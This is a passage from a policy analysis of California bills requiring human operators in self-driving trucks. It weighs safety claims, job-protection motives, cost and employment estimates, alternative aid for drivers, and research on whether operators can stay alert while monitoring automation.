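Somebody has to judge when *F* is low enough for the operator to leave, and the supporters did not trust the DMV to do it. Companies had certified under penalty of perjury that their cars could obey California's traffic laws, yet robotaxis with DMV permits had hit a cyclist and a fire engine. Some had also driven in heavy rain, which their permits did not allow, and shut down in the street. The League of California Cities cited 92 incidents San Francisco officials recorded over seven months. Laura Friedman, who chaired the Assembly's transport committee in 2023, said that a human who drove like some of these cars would probably have lost their licence, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Trucks Need Human Operator Under California Bill*.

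Legislators also objected to the DMV's secrecy. When someone asked for Waymo's crash reports in 2021, the DMV invited the company to seek a court order against their release. It then agreed to let Waymo black out most of the details for at least two years, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The DMV had also spent more than two years investigating whether Tesla's use of the name "Full Self-Driving" broke the state's marketing rules. Friedman said that the DMV's handling of Tesla "really tilted the balance" towards supporting AB 316. The industry replied, correctly, that the bill would not affect Tesla's cars, but Friedman was objecting to the DMV's judgement.

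Cruise became the supporters' main example. In August 2023 its robotaxis blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could formally penalize a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The October crash followed, and the video of it was incomplete. According to committee staff, it stopped right after the initial collision.

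The Assembly committee counted 24 days between the crash and the suspension, but the California DMV's dates, 2 and 24 October, are 22 days apart. The grounds for the suspension in the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) include that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The committee cited the delay as evidence of a lax regulator, which is only partly fair because the DMV could not act on footage it had not seen. Committee staff also overstated their case when they wrote in April 2024 that the DMV had never suspended a permit over vehicle performance. They had held that view in 2023, but the DMV suspended Cruise's permit partly on those grounds.

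When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, it let the company continue testing with a safety driver. It had earlier revoked the permit of another developer, Pony.ai, after one of its test cars hit a centre divider and a road sign in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of the automated system shutting down. The DMV restored that permit by late 2022, but only with a safety driver on board. Supporters can fairly say that the DMV requires a human backup when it doubts a system. In both cases, though, it had specific reasons to think that *F* was high.

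The 2026 rules address some of the complaints about missing information. Whichever permit they hold, companies must now report crashes. They must also report hard braking on faster roads during testing, and each time a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and has to be retrieved or driven away, including how long it was stuck. Enforcement is still uncertain because the new police notices for traffic violations carry no specified penalty.

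Distrust of the DMV is a reason to let someone else decide or to make companies disclose more, but it has no bearing on how many errors an operator would catch. A legislature making the decision would need the same evidence as the DMV and would have less technical expertise to judge it.

The Teamsters have sued over the new rules, alleging that the DMV adopted them through a shortcut meant for changes with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year. The union also says that Becerra, as a candidate for governor, committed to reversing the rules on heavy trucks. If he does, supporters of requiring a human operator could get what they want through the DMV without passing another bill.

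## The case that the requirement protects jobs, not safety

Opponents of the California bills argued that an operator requirement would make roads more dangerous by keeping safer trucks off them, and that it mainly benefited truck drivers. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA) and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the opposition, and developers such as Aurora and Kodiak joined it. Free-market think tanks, including the R Street Institute, have published similar arguments.

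### Why the industry calls the requirement a ban

AVIA and CalChamber often pointed out that automated trucks don't drive drunk, send texts or fall asleep. As an argument against the bills, this also depends on cost, because a truck with an operator on board would still drive itself. If companies have to pay someone to sit in the cab, few will buy the technology, and people who sometimes drive tired or distracted will go on driving most trucks.

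Research quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 316 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2023) put labour at about 40% of the cost of trucking and the truck itself at another 16%. Automation would also reduce the truck cost, partly because a truck with nobody on board need not stop for a driver's breaks. Requiring an operator would bring back the wage and probably the breaks.

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA) argues that requiring a person in the truck amounts to a ban. Its director, Jeff Farrah, called AB 316 "a preemptive technology ban" that would "lock in the devastating safety status quo", according to the trade magazine CCJ. In a letter opposing a Colorado bill that required only a human observer, AVIA (2026) wrote that the rule would "effectively prohibit autonomous trucking operations".

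Aguiar-Curry called the word "ban" a "disheartening mischaracterization" of AB 316, since the bill allowed testing and deployment with an operator. She was right about what the bill said, but the industry had a point that requiring an operator could amount to a ban economically.

If automated trucks are safer than human drivers, and the bills would have kept companies from buying them, the bills would have led to more deaths. Both conditions are uncertain. Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Aurora had an observer in the cab on one Texas route at a key partner's request, so a person on board did not stop the company from operating. But a developer can more easily afford an observer on one early route than across a whole fleet.

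Opponents also cite a Teamsters labour contract. Reason's *The Teamsters Want To Keep Transportation Costs Higher* (2025) reports that the union's freight agreement for 2023 to 2028 bars ABF Freight, a company with 7,000 drivers, from using robots or self-driving vehicles. It also bars the company from moving freight in any vehicle without a "bargaining unit driver", meaning a driver from the group of workers the union represents. A licensed driver from outside that group could watch the road just as well, so the clause is about who gets the job. It shows that the union has a strong interest in these jobs, but that is to be expected in a labour contract, and the union could still be sincere about safety.

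The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) goes further, arguing that the union's safety language serves "to conceal a labor protection argument". Its evidence is that the union's lawsuit over the DMV's missing economic study asks the court to throw out the 2026 rules instead of ordering the study. R Street concedes that the complaint "may have merit". Its inference about the union's motive is weak, because people who think an agency adopted a rule unlawfully usually ask a court to set it aside, and because the union openly raised the threat to jobs in the lawsuit.

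### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes coalitions in which one group supplies the moral reason for a regulation and another makes money from it. The title refers to American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close.

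Yandle developed the idea after reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government. He had expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. He concluded that industry and labour both want regulators to shield them from competitors, new technology and "losses that threaten profits and jobs".

Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argued that a lasting rule of this kind needs both groups, and that its details often show what the bootleggers want. Bootleggers would support a ban on Sunday sales, for instance, but not a ban on Sunday drinking. His main example was a 1977 federal law that made every new coal-fired power plant install costly scrubbers, devices that clean its exhaust. The rule pleased most environmental groups, but it also helped producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because plants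 that burned cleaner western coal still had to pay for scrubbers.

Yandle saw a warning sign in rules that dictate a method instead of a result. The California bills dictated a method by requiring a person in the truck, whereas a performance rule might have set a maximum crash rate and let companies decide how to meet it.

The coalition fits the theory fairly well too. The Teamsters and other unions stood to keep jobs, while highway patrol officers, firefighters and city governments could speak for the public. After Newsom vetoed AB 316, Aguiar-Curry defended the bill by naming police, firefighters and highway patrol personnel among its supporters, but she did not mention the unions that had sponsored it (Office of Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, *Assembly Speaker pro Tempore Issues Statement on Veto of AB 316*, 2023).

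But Yandle's bootleggers stay in the background, whereas the Teamsters openly sponsored the bill and drove a convoy of trucks from Los Angeles to Sacramento to rally for it. Truck drivers also share the highway with automated trucks all day, so they have a personal interest in safety as well as wages. The highway patrol officers and firefighters who also backed the bill did so through their own workers' organisations, so they were not entirely separate from organised labour.

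Some of these public safety groups were missing from the later campaign. The highway patrol officers' association, the firefighters and the League of California Cities all supported AB 316 in 2023, but none of them is on the list of AB 33's supporters that California Senate Transportation Committee staff compiled in August 2025. That list does include San Francisco's supervisors and a few consumer and road users' groups. The missing groups may have found deliveries less worrying than heavy trucks, or just had other priorities.

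### Does the rule treat equal risks equally?

Pretext means giving one reason to hide the real one. One way to test for it is to ask what a bill written only for safety would look like. Such a bill would treat equal dangers alike, require the operator to do safety work, and let the trucks run without the operator once they have proved safe. Its stated reasons would not need to mention jobs.

AB 316 and AB 2286 do reasonably well on equal treatment. They covered automated vehicles above about 10,000 pounds whether they carried goods or passengers, so a driverless bus would have needed an operator, just as a truck would. Supporters can justify the weight threshold on safety grounds, because heavy vehicles do more damage. But the broad coverage also suited a coalition that included bus drivers, so it does not rule out an interest in protecting jobs.

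AB 33 would have required a human operator in a car delivering a parcel to a house, but not in the same car carrying a passenger there. The California Senate Committee on Transportation's *AB 33 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) quotes AVIA's objection that a ban based only on what a vehicle carries "demonstrates that safety is not a concern" of the bill. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Transportation had already asked, in *AB 33 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), why the state should restrict light deliveries when it let driverless cars carry "far more precious cargo, a human".

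The staff gave the example of Nuro, whose small delivery vehicle has no place for a driver. Nuro had held a commercial permit since December 2020 and could drive only in fair weather, at no more than 25 miles per hour. AB 33 would have taken this vehicle off the road, while a heavy truck with no one in the cab could still have travelled between depots if the DMV allowed it. An earlier version, which LegiPlex summarises, was even less consistent. It exempted restaurant meals, so a driverless car could have delivered a hot pizza from a restaurant but not a frozen one from a supermarket.

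Weight cannot explain these distinctions. Aguiar-Curry argued that deliveries would put many more automated vehicles on neighbourhood streets, where human oversight mattered most. More vehicles would mean more chances of a crash, but robotaxis use the same streets. Legislators are free to deal with one service at a time, as supporters could point out, but that doesn't explain why they would begin with parcels.

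### Does the operator have to do anything?

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2286* (2024), like AB 316, required the operator to be "physically present" but not to watch the road.

State law already required more of test drivers, who must monitor the vehicle and be ready to take control. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2023) amended the section of the Vehicle Code that imposes those duties but did not extend them to commercial service. The same section counts someone outside the driver's seat as an "operator" if they switched the system on. A person asleep in the berth of a commercial truck could arguably have met AB 316's requirement.

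Supporters can reply that the training and licence requirements make sense only if the operator is meant to drive when necessary. AB 2286 also required annual reports on when automated driving was switched off and who or what had switched it off. Those reports would have given the state some evidence of how often operators stepped in.

The union had asked for similar records nationally. Its federal policy principles (Teamsters, 2023) called for data recorders, limits on where automated vehicles may operate and public reports whenever a human operator takes back control. A union that wanted only to keep operators employed would have less reason to ask for data that might show they were unnecessary. But the Teamsters also wanted to stop companies from using the recorders to discipline operators. That protection can make operators more willing to report mistakes, but it can also shield inattentive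 ones.

### Can the operator leave once the trucks are safe?

CalChamber complained that AB 316 would have "codified an arbitrary date" for keeping a human on board (*CalChamber (2024)*). The date in the bill was a deadline for the DMV's report, and nothing in the bill would have ended the operator requirement automatically.

AB 2286 worked the same way. It set no safety standard for running a truck without an operator. In preparing its report, the DMV had to consult the state's labour agency on "worker displacement and shortcomings in retraining opportunities". The DMV could have found the trucks safe and still recommended keeping operators because drivers would otherwise lose work.

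The DMV had to write the report only "upon appropriation by the Legislature", meaning once legislators had provided the money. No permit for driverless service could come before the report and a hearing, so legislators could have kept the operator on board indefinitely by not funding the report. AB 33 had the same condition, and the DMV estimated its own costs under that bill at about $1.23 million a year for five years.

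Existing law already allowed the DMV to require a driver in the seat if its review of a company's application showed that one was necessary for safety. A legislature concerned only with safety could have made that requirement the default and specified what evidence a company needed to have it lifted. The bills instead left the decision to a vote of the legislature and the governor's approval, and set no standard for either to apply.

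Supporters answered that they did not trust the DMV to decide alone and that the bills did require a safety review, with advice from the highway patrol and independent experts. They could add that a crash threshold would have been hard to defend in 2023 with so little data. The DMV's own 2026 rules don't set one either. Those are good reasons for a flexible review, but they don't explain why employment should affect the decision to remove a safety device.

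### Do the bills mention jobs?

California's bills to require a human operator prominently mention jobs. The first aim listed in both AB 316 and AB 2286 is to "prioritize public safety, job security, and infrastructure needs". AB 33, as amended after the California Senate Transportation Committee approved it, has four findings. One concerns road safety alone, two concern jobs and the economy, and the last combines safety with job security.

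The sponsors of AB 33 also presented it as a way to protect jobs. When the bill passed its first committee, the Teamsters (2025) called it "Critical to Protecting Middle Class Jobs" in the headline of their announcement. The California Labor Federation wrote that the bill's purpose was "job protection and consumer safety".

These statements leave little doubt that protecting jobs was one purpose of the bills, but they also make it hard to argue that anyone was hiding it. The Teamsters even used the companies' safety claims to defend the jobs, arguing that companies that cared only about safety should not mind keeping the driver. In 2023, the California union tweeted that if automated vehicles were really "all about road safety", supporting AB 316 should be "a no brainer" (quoted in Britschgi (2023), *California Considers Union-Backed Bill Requiring Driverless Trucks To Have a Driver*).

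Supporters can also argue that lawmakers are entitled to protect both safety and jobs. Opponents did not really dispute this. In his vetoes, Newsom promised to address the effect on workers, and CalChamber (2023) hoped the DMV's process would bring in automated trucks "without disrupting the current job market in the trucking industry".

A more accurate criticism is that safety concerns alone would not have produced these bills in this form. This is convincing for AB 33 but less certain for AB 316 and AB 2286, because legislators who worried about heavy trucks and distrusted the DMV might have written similar bills without any interest in jobs.

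### The opponents' own interests

The developers making the safety argument also have a commercial interest in it. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told Congress that the company was building a system to operate vehicles "without the need for a human operator in the vehicle". A law requiring an operator would remove much of what Aurora has to sell.

According to 404 Media's *Lobbyists Push Self-Driving Trucks Law Through California, No Safety Operators Required*, AVIA, Waymo, Aurora, Daimler Trucks and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group lobbied against AB 316. They reported a combined $333,000 of lobbying in California in 2023 before the bill was vetoed, though some of it concerned other measures. The Silicon Valley group also bought a $263 dinner for two officials in the governor's business office. One was the office's director, Dee Dee Myers, who later wrote to Aguiar-Curry opposing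 the bill. Myers's office said it had met with both sides and wanted to encourage innovation and jobs.

R Street and similar think tanks have an ideological interest, since they generally want governments to let companies try new technology without asking permission. CalChamber represents businesses, many of which would benefit from cheaper freight.

Opponents of human-operator requirements include public-interest groups that don't sell automated trucks. The Institute for Safer Trucking signed a letter against AB 316 alongside developers and business groups, and the National Federation of the Blind of California opposed AB 33.

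The tests for pretext also cast doubt on the industry's argument. AVIA said that AB 33's uneven coverage showed its purpose, but it had also opposed AB 316 and AB 2286, which treated goods and passengers alike, so extending AB 33 to passengers would not have won its support.

AVIA's evidence was also less specific than its claims. In the Colorado letter, it cited more than 145 million automated miles as proof of safety without saying how many were driven by trucks or how many had a person on board. It had used the same total in California a year earlier. If cars drove most of those miles, the total would be little evidence that an 80,000-pound truck is safe, and miles driven with a safety driver cannot show that trucks are safe without one.

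The industry has been no more careful in its claims about employment. In a 2023 Fortune article, AVIA's Farrah assured truck drivers that "you will still be able to be a truck driver tomorrow". In a 2022 study, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed AB 316, had predicted layoffs if companies adopted automated trucks quickly.

### What a bill's purpose says about its effects

Failing one of these tests suggests that safety does not fully explain a bill's wording, but it does not show why the 105 legislators who voted for AB 316 did so. Drafters make compromises and leave gaps, and some legislators may have voted for safety and others for jobs.

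The tests are even weaker evidence of whether the requirement prevents crashes. An operator who catches a truck's mistake prevents the same crash whether legislators wanted to save lives or protect wages. Likewise, a Sunday closing law might reduce drinking even if bootleggers helped to pass it. A sponsor who sincerely wants safety can also write a rule that prevents no crashes.

The exception is the test of what the operator has to do, because an operator who may sleep will catch fewer mistakes than one who must watch the road. A legislature could fix that by giving the permanent operator the duties California already gives test drivers. The rule would then be better evidence of a concern for safety, but it would prevent crashes only if people could carry out those duties.

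## The case for protecting drivers' jobs openly

A third position holds that protecting livelihoods is a proper aim of law, so a legislature may require a person in a truck just to keep that person employed, without claiming that the rule prevents crashes. Legislatures don't need a safety argument to set minimum wages or to make large employers give notice before mass layoffs.

### Who argues for it

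Hardly anyone in the California dispute relied on this argument alone. Labour leaders spoke mostly about safety when they launched AB 316. The *Los Angeles Times* article *The future of the $900-billion U.S. trucking industry could be decided in California* (2023) described this emphasis as "seemingly tailored to appeal to the driving public".

They also argued for protecting jobs. Aguiar-Curry warned that automated heavy vehicles could "displace large portions of the workforce", according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. The California Labor Federation wanted technology that "benefits workers and is not just a cost-cutting strategy". Xavier Becerra, then running for governor, posted in March 2026 that "jobs and safety come first" and "Trucks still need drivers". Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* notes that he did so after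 pressure from organised labour.

Among scholars, the sociologist Steve Viscelli comes closest to making this case. In *Driverless?* (2018), a report for UC Berkeley's labour centre and the group Working Partnerships USA, he argued that trucking is so competitive that workers often bear the cost of changes in the industry. He wanted public policy to spread the gains from automation more widely, though he did not propose putting a person in every cab.

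The fairness argument is that cheaper freight helps millions of people a little, while a driver who loses a career loses a great deal. Teamsters California (2026) makes a separate argument, that a change "this sweeping should be handled through the legislature". The DMV has expertise in vehicles and licences but no special knowledge of how to divide the savings between freight customers and drivers. Teamsters California also cites a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human operator, although the result does not show whether those voters were thinking of jobs or of crashes.

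Anyone who defends a mandate on these grounds still has to explain why truck drivers should get protection that other workers threatened by automation do not. Employers also struggle to keep drivers in many of these jobs. Committee staff cited turnover of nearly 100% a year in long-haul trucking, although that figure includes drivers who switch companies.

### How many jobs are at stake

The figures in the dispute range from none to more than 400,000, partly because they count different people in different places.

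In September 2023, Teamsters officials said California had about 200,000 commercial truck drivers, according to *Bill requiring human drivers for self-driving trucks vetoed by California Gov. Gavin Newsom* (2023), an Associated Press story in Fortune. In the same story, Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state. Her figure is higher than the Teamsters' count of drivers, so she must have used a different count or included other work that depends on trucking.

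The Teamsters also use the figure of 200,000 in their 2026 lawsuit, but as a forecast of job losses. Riquelmy, in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*, reports that the union claims the new rules could eventually put over 200,000 California truck drivers out of work, counting only employees. Engadget reaches 400,000 by adding a similar number of self-employed drivers.

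*Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), by the developer Torc, has almost the same number, but as a count of all long-haul drivers in the United States: about 400,000 out of 3.3 million truck drivers.

The most precise figure, 461,481, is also national and comes from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group's 2022 study. Committee staff quoted it just after an estimate of new jobs in California, without saying it covered the whole country.

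| Figure | Source | Who is counted | Where | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200,000 | Teamsters officials, in Fortune | Commercial truck drivers | California | People in the job |
| 250,000 | Gonzalez Fletcher, in Fortune | Not specified | California | Jobs lost if drivers are removed |
| More than 200,000 | Lawsuit, in Riquelmy | Employee semi-truck drivers | California | Jobs that could eventually go |
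| 400,000 or more | Engadget | Employee and self-employed drivers | California | Jobs that could be affected |
| About 400,000 | Torc | Long-haul drivers | United States | People in the job |
| 461,481 | Silicon Valley Leadership Group study | Long-distance drivers at for-hire trucking firms | United States, 2018 | Jobs that may be at risk |
| 294,000 | Viscelli | Long-distance drivers with few specialised tasks | United States | Jobs automation could replace |

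Waschik (2021), in *Evaluating the impact of autonomous long-haul trucking deployment in California using USAGE-Hwy*, derived the 461,481 figure from the 895,670 heavy-truck drivers at for-hire trucking firms in 2018. He assumed that 51.52% of them drove long distances, because a 2002 survey showed that about that share of such firms' heavy trucks ranged more than 200 miles. The same method gave another 77,738 long-distance drivers at companies that haul their own goods, for a total of about 539,000. These figures are inexact because they depend on a survey from 2002.

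Viscelli instead used interviews with engineers, companies and drivers to work out which kinds of trucking suited automation. He excluded local delivery and specialised freight, which left 294,000 of roughly 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers in work that suited it.

If California's share of these jobs matches its share of the country's population, about 12%, the two national estimates imply 35,000 to 65,000 long-distance jobs at risk in the state. California's ports and farms could push the number higher, but probably not to 200,000. The lawsuit's figure makes more sense as a count of nearly everyone who drives a big rig for an employer, including local drivers whose work is harder to automate. At the same 12% share, Torc's national total would give California about 400,000 truck drivers of every kind, so losing that many jobs would mean losing nearly all of them.

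The Teamsters say the DMV claimed that its rules would eliminate no jobs. That may be true in the first year, while every heavy automated truck in California still has a safety driver, but it is hard to believe that no jobs will be lost once companies can run trucks without one.

### Machines on the highway, people in town

Viscelli considered six ways that companies might use automated trucks and judged one the most likely. It divides each long trip into three parts:

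1. A local driver picks up a trailer from a factory or warehouse and takes it to a "truck port", a yard beside the highway on the edge of a city.
2. Staff move the trailer to a driverless truck, which hauls it along the highway to another truck port.
3. A second local driver collects the trailer there and delivers it.

Developers can automate highway driving first because highways have no pedestrians and few junctions. People still drive on city streets and do much of the other work, such as paperwork and dealing with customers.

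Of Viscelli's 294,000 jobs, 211,000 were with companies that haul full trailers for one customer at a time. Those drivers earned about $47,000 to $54,000 a year, and turnover was high. The other 83,000 jobs were among the best in trucking. They were held by 51,000 drivers who hauled combined loads for several customers and averaged $69,208 a year, and 32,000 parcel drivers who averaged $59,660. Many of these drivers belonged to unions and stayed for years, so they tended to be older. The case for protecting a livelihood is strongest for this group, and much of the Teamsters' stake is in these jobs. UPS employs more Teamsters than any other company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Teamsters, Tech Firms Tangle Over Self-Driving Trucks Bill* (2023).

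Viscelli expected more than 100,000 new jobs driving to and from truck ports, as well as strong growth in local delivery. The new jobs might outnumber the lost ones, but he thought most would be worse without new labour laws. He expected conditions at truck ports to resemble those at seaports, where self-employed drivers earned an average of $28,783 and often waited for long periods without pay.

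Cheaper freight alone is unlikely to create enough local driving to replace the highway work. If a trip takes ten hours of driving, one of them on local roads, automation removes the other nine. If lower prices then increased the number of trips by half, local driving would rise to an hour and a half for each original trip, replacing half an hour of the nine lost. Much of the growth Viscelli expected came from online shopping, and some of those delivery jobs would have appeared without driverless trucks.

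California's final rules could also take away some of the local work. Where they let a driverless truck use city streets to reach a warehouse, the company may not need a truck port or a local driver.

Waschik was more optimistic. His model of the whole economy compared a future without automated trucks with three in which companies automated about 35%, 65% or 95% of long-haul trucks within 15 years. Drivers faced layoffs only at the fastest pace, and only between 2032 and 2036. At the slower speeds, enough drivers left by choice that companies could shrink their workforce without layoffs. Total employment in California rose by about 2,400 jobs in the fastest scenario, a very small gain in a state of 39 million people.

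A forecast of no layoffs can still mean far fewer driving jobs. Most current drivers would leave before their jobs disappeared, and the people who would have replaced them would have to find other work. The model also has automation starting in 2021, so its dates are too early even if the pattern is right.

The industry adds that it is short of drivers. Jeff Farrah of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wrote in Fortune in 2023 that the country needed 78,000 more drivers and that the shortage would double by 2031. Even doubled, the shortage would equal only about half of the 294,000 jobs in Viscelli's estimate.

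### What a mandate would cost

Suppose trucking costs $2.25 a mile. Committee staff quoted shares of 40% for labour and 16% for the truck, which would be 90 cents and 36 cents a mile.

Federal rules generally let a driver spend up to 11 hours at the wheel before taking 10 hours off, so a truck with one driver is idle for more than half the day. If a driverless truck covers twice as many miles over its life, the truck's cost per mile falls from 36 cents to 18. Keeping an operator on board would cost the company about $1.08 a mile: 90 cents for labour and 18 cents for the idle truck. Waschik used a McKinsey estimate that gives a similar figure, putting the saving from full autonomy at 45% of the cost of owning and running a truck, or $1.01 a mile here.

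A dollar a mile is a reasonable upper estimate of the saving from driverless trucks. The real saving would be smaller, because a truck that runs almost nonstop wears out sooner and driverless trucks need sensors and remote staff. On a 400-mile trip with 40,000 pounds of groceries, a dollar a mile comes to one cent a pound.

A mandate would keep freight prices from falling rather than raise them, because customers already pay for a driver. In a competitive industry, most of the savings from removing the driver would probably have gone to shippers and then to shoppers. Companies like Aurora would also lose sales.

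FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds* describes a study that Aurora commissioned from the consultancy Steer Group. The study projects savings of $9 billion in 2035 if companies adopt the trucks quickly, or about $26 per person in the US that year. Supporters of a mandate could reasonably call this a small price for protecting hundreds of thousands of careers.

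The cost looks larger when measured per job. If an operator covers 100,000 miles a year, $1.08 a mile comes to $108,000 a year. About $90,000 of that covers the operator's pay and benefits, and the other $18,000 is the cost of keeping the truck parked while the operator rests. The money may also buy some safety, but if the operator doesn't make the truck safer, society also loses whatever useful work that person could have done instead.

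### Would an operator keep a driver's pay and skills?

The California bills required operators to hold the right licence for the truck, which would make it harder for companies to replace drivers with cheaper staff. But the bills did not set wages or require companies to hire operators as employees, and pay for similar driving varies widely. According to Viscelli's figures, long-distance drivers in the two heavily unionised segments earned more than drivers hauling full trailers, by about $15,000 to $23,000 for combined loads and $6,000 to $13,000 for parcels, although all of them did mostly highway driving. If operators had no union, a company could argue that watching the truck is easier than driving it and should pay less.

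Operators who also drove the local legs would keep practising the harder part of the job, while an operator who stayed on the highway all day might rarely touch the controls. *Autonomous Trucking*, a University of California white paper, concludes that people will keep working in and around automated trucks, and that how regulations are designed will affect the skills and quality of those jobs.

A mandate meant only to protect jobs might let the operator sleep while the truck drove. Waschik suggested that operators might be able to take their legally required rest in the sleeper cab. The mandate would then cost much less, since the truck could keep moving, but it would protect fewer jobs. If one operator could accompany a truck for 20 hours a day instead of 10, the same freight would need about half as many operators. To preserve as many jobs as possible, the law would have to make operators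 stay awake, or at least count the whole trip as working time.

Viscelli saw more promise in convoys in which one driver leads several driverless trucks. The driver could handle unexpected situations and help if a truck broke down, and Viscelli thought this would give long-distance drivers better jobs than the truck-port model. Convoys would keep fewer drivers employed than a mandate would. AB 316 and AB 2286 would have ruled them out by requiring an operator in every truck.

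### Helping drivers directly

If driverless trucks save as much as their developers expect, the savings should be enough to help the people who lose work. Waschik estimated that even slow adoption would add about $6.5 billion a year to California's economy. Divided among 65,000 long-distance drivers, that would be $100,000 each a year. But the money would go to companies and their customers unless a law directed some of it to drivers.

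Requiring notice of automation is the cheapest way to help drivers. AB 96, a 2023 California bill that committee staff listed as related to AB 316, would require public transit districts to give unions written notice about automated vehicle technology that affects their members. A similar rule for trucking would give unions time to bargain over retraining, severance pay or who gets the new jobs. It would do little for most drivers who haul full trailers, because few of them are in a union.

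Unions can also bargain without a new law, as the Teamsters did when they won a contract that keeps self-driving vehicles out of ABF Freight until 2028. But such a contract leaves non-union competitors free to automate and charge less. A statewide mandate binds union and non-union companies alike, which is a good reason for a union to prefer it.

Retraining suits people with many working years left and a decent job to move into. Many of the best-paid long-distance drivers are older, and local driving usually pays less. Committee staff also pointed out that many long-haul drivers live in rural areas, some distance from the cities where the new short-haul jobs would be. Retraining alone is not enough for a 55-year-old driver who would have to move house and take a pay cut.

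Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the difference between a worker's old wage and a lower new one. By Viscelli's figures, a driver who went from hauling combined loads to self-employed port work would lose about $40,000 a year, and covering half of that would cost $20,000. A driver who moved from hauling full trailers to local delivery would lose between $11,000 and $18,000, so the same insurance would cost less than half as much.

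A levy on driverless miles could pay for it. If each lost job represents 100,000 miles of driving a year, a levy of 20 cents a mile would raise $20,000 a year per job, enough for the more expensive of those two cases. Companies would keep most of the saving, and the fund would grow as driverless trucks replaced more drivers. A levy would also leave the DMV free to decide whether a truck needs an operator for safety.

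The levy has its own problems. California could charge for miles driven in the state, but a driver who loses work on a route from Los Angeles to Phoenix may live in Arizona. Legislators could spend the money on something else. The fund might also exclude people who depend on truckers' business, such as the nation's truck stop workers, who number roughly 70,000 according to committee staff. A mandate would help them too, because operators would still stop to eat and rest. A payment also does not replace the work itself, which some drivers value for more than the wage.

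Viscelli proposed a council of workers, employers, technology companies and policymakers to plan and fund this kind of help, along with stronger labour standards for the new jobs. Those standards matter because a badly paid local job can last for years after wage insurance runs out.

### The review Newsom ordered

In his first veto, Newsom ordered the state's labour agency to review, in 2024, the effect on jobs. He also said he was committed to encouraging training and career paths for jobs related to the technology.

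The agency does not appear to have published any recommendations. In the *AB 2286 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor, 2024), Newsom wrote that his administration "remains committed" to working with the bill's supporters on worker protections and jobs. By the time the DMV allowed heavy automated trucks in April 2026, the state had announced no levy or wage insurance for displaced truck drivers.

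Others have done some of the groundwork. *Autonomous Trucks at a Crossroads*, a policy brief by University of California researchers, draws on interviews with 18 experts from industry, labour and government about how policy could affect trucking jobs. In 2019 the GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, recommended that the federal transport and labour departments keep bringing interested groups together to prepare for changes in the workforce. Both departments agreed, but meetings would not replace the income of drivers who lose their jobs.

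This history gives unions a practical reason to prefer a mandate even if direct help would cost less. Police can see whether a truck has someone in the cab, while promised support depends on agencies and budgets. Legislators who want to offer drivers something better than a mandate could set up the fund first and bar the DMV from issuing driverless permits for heavy trucks until the fund is ready to pay out.

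## Can a person stay alert while watching a truck drive itself?

An operator has to be watching at the right moment to catch an error that a self-driving truck has missed, and those moments would be rare. The poor truck in the earlier example makes ten dangerous errors per million miles, so an operator who covered 100,000 miles a year would face one a year in that truck and one every ten years in the better truck.

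Smaller mistakes, such as a clumsy merge, would be more common and might keep operators alert. But operators would still spend most of their time watching the truck drive well.

### Why watching is hard

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked British military personnel to watch a dial like a clock face. The pointer normally moved in single steps, and they had to report the occasional double step. The longer they watched, the more double steps they missed and the longer they took to report the rest. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

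A highway offers more to look at than Mackworth's dial, and truckers watch it for up to 11 hours a day. But if a trucker stops paying attention while steering, the truck soon drifts out of its lane, which strongly prompts the driver to look up. When the truck steers itself, looking away usually has no immediate consequence.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) applied this kind of research to people who supervise automated industrial plants. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore needed automatic alarms to catch rare faults, but then somebody had to notice when the alarms failed. A truck operator would have a similar task. The half-hour estimate came from laboratory studies, so it is at best a rough guide to truck work.

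Bainbridge thought the main irony was that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers do not know how to automate. She called the resulting work "very boring but very responsible".

Trust in the system makes the boredom worse. Bainbridge argued that operators will not check a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. After each uneventful trip, a truck's operator has more reason to expect another, and is usually right.

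Skills also fade without use. Someone who has monitored a truck for years may be a beginner again when they have to take control. Something will probably have gone wrong by then, making the job harder than usual. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later recruits would not have. The first truck operators would probably have years of driving experience, but someone hired a decade later might have driven very little since passing the licence test.

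### What experiments show about complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people miss more of a machine's failures once they rely on it. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed.

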